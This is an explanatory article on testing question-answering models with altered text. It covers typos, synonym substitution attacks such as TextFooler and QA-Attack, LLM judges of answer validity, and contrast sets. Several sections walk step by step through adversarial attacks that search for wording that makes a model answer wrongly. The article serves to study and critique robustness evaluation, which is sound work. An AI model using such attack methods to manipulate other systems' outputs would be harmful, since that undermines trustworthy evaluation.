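# More natural and more aggressive perturbations for testing the robustness of question-answering models

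## How question-answering models are tested with altered text

A question-answering model is a computer program that takes a question, sometimes with a passage to read, and returns an answer. Researchers test these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Benchmark writers edit their questions carefully, but most users don't. They mistype, leave words out, ramble, and paste in irrelevant text. A model that does well on a benchmark may do worse on questions like these, and robustness tests measure how much worse.

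A tester changes each question in a benchmark in a way that should leave the answer the same, then compares the model's accuracy on the original and altered versions. A perturbation is any such change to a question, its passage or its answer options, whether someone made it for the test or it arose naturally. The gold answer is the one the dataset counts as correct. A perturbation is valid if the gold answer is still correct afterwards and a person can still find it. A wrong answer counts against the model only if the perturbation is valid. Most of these tests use typos or swapped words, and their critics ask for perturbations that are more natural, more aggressive, or both.

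### The running example and the three task forms

Here is an invented passage:

> The bridge at Ostrey opened in 1931. The town repainted it in 1958, after a flood, and closed it to cars in 2004. Cyclists still use it.

Suppose the original question is "When did the town close the bridge to cars?" and the gold answer is 2004. A typo could change the question to "When did the town clsoe the bridge to cars?", and a word swap could change it to "When did the town shut the bridge to cars?" Both perturbations are valid because the correct answer is still 2004.

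A benchmark can present this question in three forms. In span extraction, the model marks the part of the passage that holds the answer. SQuAD, a large set of questions about Wikipedia articles, uses this form. Testers score it by exact match, which requires the marked text to be identical to the gold answer, and by F1, which gives partial credit for shared words. If the gold answer is "2004", a model that marks "in 2004" fails on exact match but gets an F1 of 0.67, because half of its words are right and it includes the whole gold answer. In multiple choice, the model picks from listed options, such as 1931, 1958, 1987 and 2004. MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects, uses this form and usually supplies no passage. In free answer, the model writes its own reply. This is easy to score when the reply ends in a number, as in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and harder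 when the reply is a sentence.

A question's format seems to affect how much a perturbation lowers accuracy, though drops measured in percentage points can overstate the difference. Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, tested five open models on questions altered to imitate typing and speech. Averaged over all the alterations, accuracy fell by 4.3 percentage points on GSM8K and by 1.1 on the multiple-choice set MMLU-Pro. But the models started at about 72% on GSM8K and 33% on MMLU-Pro, so they had much less accuracy to lose on MMLU-Pro. As a share of the starting score, the losses were roughly 6% and 3%.

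### Random typos

Four operations produce nearly all the typos in these tests: replacement (which turns "bridge" into "bridhe"), insertion ("bridghe"), deletion ("brdge") and transposition ("brdige"). A program picks words at random, applies one of the operations to each, and runs the model on the altered text. The tester sets how much of the text to change.

Programs that add typos differ in how closely they imitate human typing. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that replaces a letter only with one from a neighbouring key and swaps two letters only if different hands type them. It picks a word with probability proportional to the square root of the word's length, so "bridge" is about 1.7 times as likely to be picked as "to". It leaves numbers alone because a changed digit could change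 the correct answer. At a typo rate of 10%, the nine-word question about the bridge gets one typo. These details affect scores at high typo rates. At a rate of 70%, one Gemma model scored 38.8 on arithmetic problems with the keyboard-based typos and 12.0 with typos made by the same four operations without the keyboard rules.

*Adv-BERT* (Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2020) tested BERT, a Google language model from 2018, with six kinds of typo: inserted, deleted, swapped and mistyped characters, spellings that follow the sound of a word, and common misspellings from a Wikipedia list. Each SQuAD question was given a single typo. Exact match fell from 80.4 to 35.6 when the typo was in a random word, and to 23.6 when it was in the word to which the model's error was most sensitive. Even the random-word test was probably harsher than a single accidental typo, because the published algorithm tries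 each candidate typo on the chosen word and stops as soon as one changes the model's output.

Recent models lose far less accuracy. Hu and colleagues found that hitting a neighbouring key lowered their five models' accuracy by 4.2 points on GSM8K and 1.4 on MMLU-Pro, and that dropping a space between words lowered it by a point or less on both. As they added more errors, accuracy stayed flat until about 12% of the words contained one, then fell. With a typo in every word, it was down 30 to 40 points on GSM8K. Making three edits in each of 20% of the words lowered accuracy about twice as much as making one edit in each of 50%. A word with one error, such as "brdige", is easy to correct from context, but a word with three may be impossible to recover.

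That flat stretch does not always appear. *LANTERN* (2026) reports that accuracy on MMLU fell consistently as the typo rate rose. Zhao and colleagues found that a typo rate of 10% lowered their Qwen models' score on a multiple-choice reading test from just over 50 to about 45, averaged over many languages. In English, the effect of the same rate ranged from a slight gain for the Gemma models to a relative loss of 5.6% for Qwen. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) reports that typos in every second, third or fourth word of multiple-choice law questions had uneven effects across three models. One of them, GPT-4.1 nano, sometimes began its reply by remarking on a likely typo, although the prompt asked for only the answer.

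Typos still lower stronger models' scores somewhat. Claude Opus 4.5 lost roughly 2% on MMLU, according to Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) in *Brittlebench*. But some models now cope with much heavier noise than any typist produces. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, inserted an invisible character after every character of GSM8K problems. DeepSeek-Reasoner's score fell from 94.4% to 88.5%, while Qwen3-30B's fell from 95.6% to 57.5%. A light dose of random typos is therefore a fairly mild test for a strong current model, and a good score on it rules out few other weaknesses.

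### Substitution attacks: TextFooler

A substitution attack, unlike a random typo, targets the words that affect the model's output and replaces them with near-synonyms until the model errs. The best-known example is TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) built in *Is BERT Really Robust?* for text classification (is this film review positive?) and entailment (does the second sentence follow from the first?). It can be applied to multiple-choice question answering almost unchanged, because there too the model chooses from a short list of labels. The attacker needs only the model's answers and their probabilities, not access to its internals.

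Suppose a model reads the Ostrey passage and gives the option 2004 a probability of 0.90. (All the probabilities in this walk-through are invented.)

1. Rank the words. The attack deletes each word in turn and records how far the probability of the correct answer falls. In symbols, the importance of a word w in a text X with correct answer Y is F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w), where F_Y is the probability that the model gives to Y. If the deletion itself makes the model switch to another answer, the attack adds the rise in that other answer's probability. Say that deleting "close" brings 0.90 down to 0.40, an importance of 0.50, that "cars" scores 0.25, and that "bridge" and "town" score almost nothing. The attack skips stop words such as "the" and "when".

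2. Propose neighbours. An embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, so that similarity between words becomes closeness between points. TextFooler uses an embedding trained to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. For "close" it takes up to 50 of the nearest words, and it keeps only those whose cosine similarity to "close" (a score of 1 means the same direction) is above 0.7. The list might hold "shut", "seal" and "closure".

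3. Filter. The attack discards candidates with a different part of speech, so the noun "closure" goes. It puts each remaining candidate into the sentence, turns the old and new sentences into vectors with a second program, a sentence encoder, and discards the candidate if the two vectors are not similar enough.

4. Swap greedily. If any remaining candidate makes the model err, the attack takes the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original, and stops. If none does, it keeps the candidate that lowers the probability of the correct answer most and moves on to the next word in the ranking. Here "shut" brings 2004 down to 0.60, which is not enough. The attack keeps "shut" and turns to "cars". With "automobiles" the probability of 2004 falls to 0.30, 1958 rises to 0.45, and the attack has succeeded: "When did the town shut the bridge to automobiles?"

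The search never goes back to try "seal" with "automobiles", so when it fails, we know only that the particular sequence of synonyms it tried did not work.

The attack rarely failed against BERT. On Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses, it cut accuracy from 97.0% to 6.6% by changing about 14% of the words, using 827 queries to the model per review. On the entailment set SNLI, accuracy fell from 89.4% to 4.0%. When Jin and colleagues removed the ranking step and changed the same share of words at random, accuracy on SNLI fell only to 59.2%, so most of the drop came from choosing which words to change.

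These swaps are not always valid. Jin and colleagues found that people gave the altered texts the same labels as the originals for 92% of film reviews and 85% of SNLI items. Among the errors Jin and colleagues list, one swap replaced "shows" with "testify", so that a man "testify" ransom money to another man. Other papers reported worse results. *AdvExpander* (2020) found that human accuracy on a task of matching pairs of questions fell to 71.5% after TextFooler altered them, mostly because of poor synonyms; one swap turned a mechanical engineer into a "mechanised" one. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) found that filters strict enough to satisfy human judges cut the attack's success rate from over 80% to under 20%.

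The released TextFooler code does not filter altered text quite as the paper describes. The paper gives a word-similarity threshold of 0.7, but the developers of TextAttack, an open-source library that reimplements published attacks, found 0.5 in the code and used that value. They also found that the code leaves out a division by π in the sentence-similarity check. Comparing two published TextFooler scores therefore requires knowing which thresholds each tester used.

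### From classifiers to question answering

Span and free-answer models read a passage as well as a question and do not choose from a short list, so an attacker has to decide which text to edit and what counts as an error. QA-Attack, from *Deceiving Question-Answering Models* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2024), edits only the passage. It scores each word in two ways: by the effect of deleting it, much as TextFooler does, and by attention, the weights a neural network uses to relate each word to the others. It adds the two scores and picks the five words with the highest totals. It then blanks out each one and uses BERT to generate two replacements. Among the altered passages that change the model's answer, it keeps the one that changes the model's output scores the most.

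On SQuAD, the attack reportedly lowers the F1 score of Google's T5 from 88.9 on clean text to 4.67, compared with 10.6 under a version of TextFooler that Li and colleagues adapted to edit passages.

These numbers are weak evidence of how fragile the models were. BERT suggests words that fit the gap, but they may not mean the same thing as the original, and QA-Attack as published has no filter on meaning like TextFooler's. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the attack changes "Richard I of Normandy" to "William I of Normandy" in the passage, the model answers "William I of Normandy" to a question about who ruled the duchy, and the attack is counted as a success. This is like changing 2004 to 1998 in the Ostrey passage and marking the model wrong for answering 1998. The results on yes/no questions have a further problem, since three of the rows for BERT have exactly the same numbers as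 the rows for a different model. QA-Attack is still useful as history because it shows how the word-level method was applied to passages.

### What the scores mean

Random typos and substitution attacks produce different kinds of score. For example, a tester might have a model answer ten questions, and then run it on four altered versions of each.

| Questions | Original version | Altered versions answered correctly, out of 4 |
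|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | correct | 4 each |
| 5 and 6 | correct | 3 each |
| 7 and 8 | correct | 2 each |
| 9 | wrong | 2 |
| 10 | wrong | 0 |

The constraint set is the collection of all altered versions that the rules of the test allow, here four per question.

- Average-case accuracy is the share of correct answers over altered versions drawn from a stated distribution. If all four versions are equally likely, it is 28 out of 40, or 70%.
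- The accuracy drop is the accuracy on the originals minus the accuracy on the altered versions: 80% minus 70%, or 10 points.
- Worst-case accuracy is the share of questions that the model gets right under every version in the constraint set. Only questions 1 to 4 qualify, so it is 40%.
- Attack success rate is the share of initially correct questions for which a search finds a version that makes the model err. A search that tries everything succeeds on questions 5 to 8, which is 4 out of 8, or 50%.

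So the same answers from the same model can be reported as 70% or 40% accuracy. Random typo tests estimate the average, while attacks look for the worst case. The formal definition in *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also uses the worst case, taking the maximum loss over the permitted perturbations. But an attack is guaranteed to find the worst case only if its search is complete, and its search budget, the number of altered versions it may try per question, is nearly always too small for that. If the search had missed the one bad version of question 5, the success rate would be 37.5% and accuracy after the attack would be 50%, ten points above the true worst-case accuracy of 40%.

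The drop in accuracy can also hide changes in individual answers. An answer flips when it is correct for the original version and wrong for the altered one, or the reverse, and equal numbers of flips in each direction leave accuracy unchanged. Some flips occur without any perturbation. Hu and colleagues ran the same unaltered questions twice, with the models set to always choose the most likely word, and 7.5% of the answers still flipped because of small differences in how the hardware ordered its arithmetic. So a similar flip rate after adding typos doesn't show that the typos had an effect.

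### What typos and word swaps leave out

Typo and synonym tests keep the question almost as the benchmark's author wrote it. Someone asking about the bridge might instead type "which year did cars lose the use of the bridge", say aloud "so the bridge, um, when was it they stopped letting cars on", or use a dialect that the benchmark's author does not speak. Most of these tests also leave the passage alone, and QA-Attack changes it only a word at a time, so they cannot show what happens if the passage gives the closure first and the opening last. They also don't add irrelevant content, such as a sentence about a nearby tunnel that closed to lorries in 1996. They usually apply one kind of change at a time, but a hurried user may make a typo, phrase the question oddly and paste in a page of irrelevant text all at once.

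Calls for better tests often conflate two demands. More natural tests use altered text that is closer to what people write and say. More aggressive tests use larger changes, combined changes or a longer search for a version of the text that makes the model fail. A test can meet one demand without meeting the other. The typo "clsoe" is natural but causes few current models to fail, while TextFooler searched hard enough to bring BERT's score close to zero, partly by producing unnatural text about mechanised engineers.

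## When an altered question still has the same correct answer

Altering a question can change its correct answer. For example, the answer to "What is the value of p in 24 = 2p?" is 12, but changing one character gives "What is the value of p in 24 = 3p?", whose answer is 8. A tester who assumes that the answer is still 12 will wrongly mark a model's reply of 8 as incorrect.

*SECA* (Liang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses this pair to distinguish similarity from equivalence. Two questions are equivalent if they ask for the same thing, however different they look, so equivalence is all or nothing, while similarity is a matter of degree. The questions in this pair are nearly identical but not equivalent. "If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p?" is equivalent to the first question, even though it looks less like it than the 3p version does.

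Validity is similar to equivalence, but it requires only that the gold answer stay correct and findable. Much of the disagreement about how often perturbations go wrong arises because some testers check for validity and others for equivalence.

### Five conditions for equivalence

SECA is an attack that rewrites a multiple-choice question until the model picks a wrong option. A second language model compares the promising rewrites with the original and passes a rewrite only if it meets five conditions:

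1. The two questions entail each other, meaning that each follows logically from the other. "24 = 2p" and "doubling p gives 24" do; "24 = 2p" and "24 = 3p" don't.
2. The rewrite adds no information beyond what is in the original and the answer options.
3. It omits nothing essential.
4. It keeps the meaning of the original.
5. It has the same gold answer.

The first condition matters most, because if two questions really entail each other, neither can contain more information than the other, and they must have the same answer. Liang and colleagues also give the checking model the gold answer to the original question, which makes the fifth condition easier to apply.

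The fifth condition would be too weak on its own. "Which year came 46 years after the repainting?" has the same answer, 2004, as the question about closing the Ostrey bridge to cars, and a reader can work it out from the passage, so the swap is valid. But a model that gets the new question wrong may only have failed at addition, so we can't tell from its error how it copes with different wording.

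Most robustness tests don't need all five conditions. Someone might write, "I'm cycling to Ostrey on Sunday with my sister, when did the town close the bridge to cars?" This adds information, so it fails the second condition, but the answer is still 2004. A tester who enforced all five conditions could study rewording but not rambling or irrelevant text.

### Hard cases

Suppose the question is "When did Ostrey close its bridge to cars?" and the gold answer is still 2004. A tester might make these five changes.

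| Change | Is "2004" still in the passage? | Is the meaning the same as before? | Is 2004 still correct, and can a reader find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cars" becomes "cats" in the question | Yes | Not literally | Yes |
| The passage gains a sentence about a tunnel that closed to lorries in 1996 | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Melbury" replaces "Ostrey" in the question and the passage | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Melbury" replaces "Ostrey" in the question only | Yes | No | No |
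| The passage has the town hold a festival on the bridge in 2004 and no longer mentions the closure | Yes | No | No |

All five changes leave the answer string intact, and none strictly preserves the meaning, so a tester can't use either criterion to tell which three are valid.

R and T are next to each other on the keyboard, so it is easy to type "cats" instead of "cars". Read literally, the question about cats has no answer, and it is valid only because a reader of this passage can tell that the writer meant "cars". If the passage also said that the town closed the bridge to carts in 1950, a typo that turned "cars" into "carts" would change the correct answer. A tester therefore sometimes needs to read the passage to judge whether a typo changes the answer.

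Many typos of this kind leave the correct answer unchanged. In an example from *perturber* (Tran, 2026), a model changed its answer from wind to snow when the question became "Which off the following is NOT a form of precipitation?" Although "off" is a real word, readers would still understand the question, so the changed answer counts as a model error. Edits that change or obscure a question's meaning tend to affect short words that express logic or quantity. Romanou and colleagues found that splitting or altering "greater than" could change the meaning of a question, and that deleting "of" or "to" could leave the relation between two quantities unclear.

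Changing a name only in the question usually makes the question unanswerable or gives it a different answer. Changing the name in both the question and the passage is safe if the model has to answer from the passage. Benchmarks without passages don't allow this, because a model that can answer when a real town closed its bridge can't be expected to answer the same question about an invented town.

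The festival case is easy to miss. A careful reader would reply that the passage does not say when the bridge closed to cars. But a program that scores replies by exact match would mark the model's answer of "2004" correct, even though the passage no longer supports it.

### What automatic checks catch

The easiest check is to search the passage for the answer string. This catches edits that delete the answer, which matters in span extraction because the model cannot select text that isn't in the passage. It catches few other problems, as the table shows.

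An embedding score compares the two texts as vectors, as TextFooler's sentence filter does. Romanou and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.962 between original and altered questions, excluding paraphrases, and took it as further support for their perturbations. But a high average is weak evidence that the altered questions still have the same correct answers, because a tiny edit can change the answer. The 2p and 3p questions, for example, would score as similar, and Liang and colleagues rejected similarity scores for this reason.

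An LLM judge, which can read both texts and apply a rule such as the five conditions, is a better check, but it also makes mistakes. Liang and colleagues compared their checking model, GPT-4.1-Mini, with two people. The model accepted every rewrite that either person accepted, but one person rejected 23% of the rewrites it accepted, and the other rejected 32%. The sample was probably small, since the published ratios fit 52 pairs, of which the model accepted 31 and the two people rejected 7 and 10 of those 31.

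These errors matter for SECA's headline claim. Liang and colleagues report an equivalence error of 0.00 for the attack on all three models in their main comparison. But the checking model that produced this figure had already filtered the rewrites during the search, so a result near zero was almost guaranteed. The comparison with two people suggests that a person could still reject a substantial share of the successful rewrites.

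Paraphrases raise a similar problem in Brittlebench, Romanou and colleagues' test suite. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and also scored them from 1 to 5. Three people scored them too, with some deliberately bad paraphrases mixed in as a check on their scoring. About 98% of their ratings were 4 or 5, and GPT-4o matched their rounded average 83% of the time. The high ratings are reassuring about the paraphrases, but with so few low scores, the comparison is a limited test of GPT-4o as a judge.

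### Why one judge finds 99.8% and another 74%

Romanou and colleagues had GPT-5 judge 2,400 questions from six benchmarks, altered by adding typos, deleting small words, or merging or splitting words. All but five (99.8%) passed.

IBM's perturber produced a much lower figure. This library contains 68 text edits in 11 families, including typos, layout changes and paraphrases. It applies one edit at a time, so that two studies of "typos" can use exactly the same typos. Tran used Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, to compare 313 pairs of original and edited text. Llama rated the meaning as the same in every pair for layout changes, equivalent notations such as different date formats, and padding such as blank lines, but in 74% of pairs for word-level edits.

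The two judges applied different tests. GPT-5 checked whether an edit changed or removed crucial information, so that the question could no longer be reliably answered with the same gold answer. Llama checked whether two texts meant the same. "When town close bridge cars?" easily passes the first test, but a strict judge could fail it on the second. Perturber's word-level edits also include swaps such as "their" for "there", which change the literal meaning of a sentence without making it hard to understand.

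Other differences may have contributed to the gap. The two papers used different judge models and different edits. Tran's pairs came from only six source texts, some of which, such as the sentence about the quick brown fox, are not questions and have no gold answer to preserve. Tran says the six texts are enough to show that the method works but not to rank the edits. Asking one judge both questions about the same pairs would show how much of the gap comes from the wording, but neither paper does this.

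Tran also checked the judge by measuring edit distance, the amount of text that an edit alters, because a verdict of "same meaning" is not very informative if the text barely changed. The median was 0.13 for character edits and as high as 0.52 for rewrites by a language model. Embedding similarity was a less useful check because it tended to agree with the judge (a rank correlation of 0.57, against −0.37 for edit distance). As a control, Tran included edits that deliberately change the content, for instance by adding hidden instructions. The judge labeled 15% of these "same meaning", compared with 67% of edits meant to preserve meaning.

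The judge can usually spot a gross change, but it makes errors in both directions. It accepted a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France", which asks for a reason instead of a city. It also gave low scores to rewrites of JSON schemas, which are formal descriptions of how data should be laid out, even though the rewrites allow exactly the same data as the originals. Tran attributes the low scores to the judge and to the shortage of JSON examples.

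The low scores for character edits are harder to interpret. One of these edits replaces a Latin "a" with a Cyrillic letter that looks identical. Tran describes the family's low score as expected, because the edits disturb the text on purpose while a reader still recovers the meaning. But if a reader recovers the meaning, it is wrong to judge that the meaning has changed. A language model may be a poor judge of these edits because they are hard for language models to process.

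The 99.8% figure may be too high. Three experts also labelled a sample of Brittlebench's altered questions, and GPT-5 agreed with them on 94%. GPT-5 judged only about 1 question in 500 invalid, so if the sample was typical, nearly all the disagreements were over questions that GPT-5 accepted and the experts rejected. The experts' pass rate would then be about 94%, which is still well above perturber's 74% but means that about 6 questions in every 100 were invalid.

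### Asking people to answer

The most direct check is to give people only the altered question and see whether they reach the gold answer. Romanou and colleagues instead showed people both versions and asked whether anything important had changed. Someone who has just read "bridge" will easily read "brdige", and may overestimate how easily others who haven't seen the original could read it.

*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) used human labels to filter attacks on a large scale. It applied 14 attack methods, including TextFooler, to five language tasks. Most of the tasks were not question answering, although one was to judge whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. A program kept only the texts that fooled three models, and discarded word-level attacks that changed more than 15% of the words. Five people then labelled each text. Only about 10% of the altered texts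 got the original label from at least four of them.

Some of that 90% loss may come from items that were unclear before they were altered, since people don't agree perfectly on ordinary test items either. To estimate the damage fairly, similar people would need to label the unaltered items too. The program's filter may also have increased the loss. It keeps altered texts that change the answers of three models, which can happen because the models make a mistake or because the correct answer has changed.

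Even with the invalid items removed, the attacks still exposed real weaknesses. On the finished benchmark, which also includes examples written by people, ELECTRA, a strong model of the time, scored 41.69 on average, compared with 93.16 on the original tasks. Because the benchmark's items were chosen for being hard, this drop doesn't measure how often ELECTRA would have failed on altered text in general.

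### Counting failures after people reject some

Suppose a model answers 100 questions correctly, and an attack finds altered versions of 60 of them that the model gets wrong. People read the 60 altered questions and reject 18 of them (30%) as invalid. That leaves 42, so the attack success rate falls from 60% to 42%.

The lower figure is fairer to the model, but it can understate what the attack could have done. It counts the 18 rejected questions as failed attacks, although the search stopped on each one as soon as it found an altered version that changed the model's answer. If the search had discarded that invalid version and continued, it might have found a valid one that also changed the model's answer. If it had done so for 10 of the 18 questions, the success rate would have been 52%.

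So if the reviewers judged correctly, 42% is a minimum. Leaving out the 18 questions, whose outcomes are unknown, gives 42 out of 82, or 51%. A paper that reports only one of these percentages should state how it treated the rejected questions.

An attack such as SECA avoids this loss by checking validity during its search, so it can discard a bad rewrite and continue. But it then depends on the judge that does the checking. Changing a question's correct answer is an easy way to change a model's answer, and a long search has many chances to find a rewrite of this kind that the judge wrongly accepts. People therefore still need to review the results.

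Reviewing only the successful attacks can also miss errors by the model. In the example, nobody checks the 40 questions on which the model's answer never changed. Some of those alterations may have changed the correct answer, so the model may have been wrong to keep its old one.

### Answers that should have changed

A model can pass a robustness test because it uses too little of the text. Suppose a model always answers questions about Ostrey with the last year in the passage. It will answer 2004 when asked about the closure to cars, no matter how many typos or synonyms the question contains. A small edit that changes the correct answer, such as asking "When did the town repaint the bridge?", exposes this.

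*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova et al., 2020) proposed building tests from such edits. A contrast set is a group of inputs close to an original test item, most of them with a different gold answer. Formally, it is a sample from {(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε}, where x is the original item, x′ is an altered one with gold answer y′, d measures the distance between them and ε is the limit on that distance. In practice, Gardner and colleagues relied on experts to decide which edits were small but meaningful, rather than calculating d.

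A model is consistent on a contrast set only if it answers every item correctly. Consistency resembles worst-case accuracy, except that the correct answer varies within the set. The model that always picks the last year would get the closure question right and the repainting question wrong, so it would not be consistent.

One of their examples comes from a reading test about who or what a phrase refers to. In the original passage, a secret agent named Matt Helm must stop the villain Tung-Tze, "armed with spy gadgets". In the altered passage, Helm must stop Tung-Tze "even though he is armed with spy gadgets". The question is who has the gadgets, and the added words change the answer from Helm to Tung-Tze.

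Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten existing datasets, and some models performed up to 25% worse on them than on the original tests. They didn't run models while writing the edits, to avoid tailoring the sets to one model's weaknesses. For many of the datasets, one person could produce 1,000 items in about a week. A bad result shows that a model has missed something, but a good result is less informative because the experts can write only a few of the possible edits.

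Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, turned the same idea into an automatic attack. They used SQuAD2.0, a version of SQuAD in which some questions have no answer in the passage and the model can say so. The attack swaps names in the question for other names of the same type, or ordinary words for others with the same part of speech. It looks for a question that no longer has the same answer but to which the model gives that answer with even more confidence:

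P(ŷ | x′) > P(ŷ | x)

Here x is the original question with its passage, x′ is the altered version, and ŷ is the model's answer to the original. In one example, BERT read a passage about a fort that the Spanish had captured and renamed San Mateo. When asked what Fort Caroline was renamed, it answered "San Mateo" with 98% probability. When asked what Robert Oppenheimer was renamed, it gave the same answer with 99% probability.

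With a large search budget, attacks that changed names succeeded on 54.7% of the questions that BERT tried to answer, and attacks that changed other words succeeded on up to 95%. Validity is a problem here too, but these edits are supposed to change the correct answer rather than preserve it. Welbl and colleagues read 100 successful attacks of each type. Of the name changes, 84% produced well-formed questions that needed a different answer or had none, compared with only 51% of the other word changes. The rest had bad grammar, made no sense (as in "Who built the monks?") or still had the same answer.

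Applying those shares to the success rates leaves about 46% for names and 48% for other words, so most of the apparent advantage of word swaps disappears. Like the 42% above, both figures are rough minimums because many questions had more than one successful alteration, so a question with an invalid alteration may also have a valid one.

When Welbl and colleagues added questions with swapped names to the training data and labelled them unanswerable, the attack's success rate fell from 54.7% to 18.9%. BERT's overall F1 score stayed at 76.5, but its score on answerable questions fell from 77.1 to 72.2. The model had become more likely to label questions unanswerable, including ones that had answers. A test that used only answer-changing edits would have shown the improvement but not the lower score on answerable questions.

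These results are for models from 2020, but a related weakness persists. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight large language models and several older ones on text with whole classes of words removed. Their main task was language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They measured how much of a model's performance above chance survived:

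R = 100 × (score on damaged text − chance) / (score on clean text − chance)

An older model, RoBERTa, scored 87.8% on clean text from MNLI, a widely used inference benchmark where guessing gives 33.3%. When all nouns were removed, it kept 72% of its above-chance performance (R = 72) and still got about 73% of the items right. Every model that answered without reasoning first kept between 36% and 72% of its above-chance performance on MNLI. In earlier work, people had found many such items difficult or impossible to label. Although the recorded answer is unchanged, the perturbation is not valid if a person can no longer find that answer, and a model's correct reply is then not evidence that it read the text well.

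On ANLI, a benchmark written to fool strong models, the same systems kept only 14% to 29%, probably because MNLI has more clues in its wording. Words such as "not" and "never" in the second sentence often indicate contradiction, and they remain when the nouns are removed.

The models might instead have memorised MNLI, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made 368 new items from texts published after 1 September 2026. With nouns removed from the items, all eight language models kept more of their performance on new items in MNLI's style (50% to 75%) than on items written to avoid its best-known clues (37% to 57%). With only nouns and verbs left, which removes words like "not", all seven models tested kept more of their performance on the items written to avoid those clues. Most of the new items had only one volunteer's label, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but memorisation can't explain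 a pattern in items the models had never seen.

One experiment on question answering used 1,519 yes/no questions about biomedicine from the BioASQ benchmark. With the evidence passages removed, the models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance. The questions gave away little, so the models most likely knew the answers already. This undermines any robustness test that alters the passages, because a model that doesn't need the passage will answer correctly however badly the tester damages it.

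## What it can mean for a perturbation to be natural

Suppose a tester wants a more natural version of "When did the town close the bridge to cars?" A question that a user really mistyped would qualify, and so would a polished paraphrase by a language model, but for different reasons. Researchers use "natural" in at least four senses:

- A fluent text is grammatical and coherent, whoever or whatever wrote it.
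- An unsuspicious text is one that readers don't recognise as altered.
- A naturally occurring text is one that somebody produced for their own purposes, not to test a model.
- A representative test contains each kind of perturbation as often as it appears in a stated kind of real use.

A single question can be fluent, unsuspicious or naturally occurring, but only a whole test can be representative.

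### Fluent

Testers usually measure fluency with a program. A grammar checker such as LanguageTool, which is open-source, applies thousands of hand-written rules and counts the errors. Another measure, perplexity, uses a language model and is low when the model gives each word a high probability. For a text of N words,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log P(word | the words before it))

If every word has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20.

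These two measures can disagree. In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) built a simple attack that splits words, swaps letters and adds irrelevant words. It broke grammar more severely than the published attacks they compared it with, yet its texts scored as more fluent on perplexity. The researchers suspect this happened because the language model's training data contained a lot of informal writing, such as tweets, that resembles the attack's output.

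A count of grammar errors also needs a baseline, because people make mistakes too. Morris and colleagues ran LanguageTool on original reviews and versions altered by TextFooler and another synonym attack. Half of TextFooler's alterations increased the number of errors. Some of the new errors were ones people rarely make. "A" or "an" before a plural, as in "a grates, lanky flick", appeared 20 times in the originals and 294 times in the altered texts.

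### Unsuspicious

Morris and colleagues tested whether altered texts are suspicious by mixing them with originals and asking people which ones a computer had altered. If nobody could tell, the judges would be right about half the time. They were right 69.2% of the time on film-review sentences altered by TextFooler, and 58.8% after Morris and colleagues tightened the attack's filters.

Whether a perturbation seems natural depends on the setting. "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" is grammatical and means the same as Shakespeare's line, but a reader of the sonnet would notice the change. It also depends on the reader. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text* (2025) reports that such people recognise machine-written text without any training, from its tone and originality as well as its vocabulary. They judged whole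 pieces of writing, though, and a one-line question contains far fewer clues.

### Naturally occurring

To tell whether a text occurred naturally, a tester needs a record of its origin, such as a search log or the edit history of a Wikipedia article. The text alone is not enough, because a typo like "clsoe" is naturally occurring if a user typed it but an imitation if a program produced it.

A typo generated by a program and the same typo taken from a log of users' questions give the model the same input, so the source of a single typo makes no difference to the score. The source matters for a collection of typos, because a program makes only the errors its author thought of, at rates its author chose, while a log also contains errors that nobody would have thought to include.

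Asking people whether a text looks natural is a poor substitute for knowing its origin. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes such a check for ReCode, a robustness test for models that write code. Five people who knew Python rated each of 300 altered and unaltered items as natural (1), possible in practice but rare (0.5) or not natural (0). The altered items scored 14% lower on average, mainly because of typos and changed capitals. But real users often make typos, so the raters may have been judging fluency as well as whether anyone would write the text.

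### Representative

In a representative test, each kind of question makes up the same share as it does in reality. The model's overall accuracy is the sum of w × a over all kinds, where w is a kind's share of the questions and a is the model's accuracy on that kind.

Suppose a model is 80% accurate on most questions but only 50% accurate on those written in a certain dialect. If 1% of users write in the dialect, overall accuracy is 79.7%, so the problem barely affects the test result. If the model serves a library in a region where 40% of users write in it, overall accuracy is 68%. The dialect questions are naturally occurring in both cases. A tester who wants to know how well the model serves these speakers has to report their accuracy separately.

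Getting the mix wrong can change a practical decision. *The Coverage Illusion* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) shows this for the Danish National Encyclopedia's question-answering system, which searches about 240,000 articles and writes an answer from what it finds. The study tested how often it helps to have a language model write a hypothetical answer first and then search for articles that resemble it. It compared 1,000 real queries from the system's logs with three sets of 1,000 machine-written queries. The real queries had a median length of 5.5 words and were often just a topic, such as "Human anatomy". GPT-5.2 wrote the first machine-written set. Its queries were long and chatty, so a second model rewrote them as ordinary questions for the second set and as short strings of keywords for the third.

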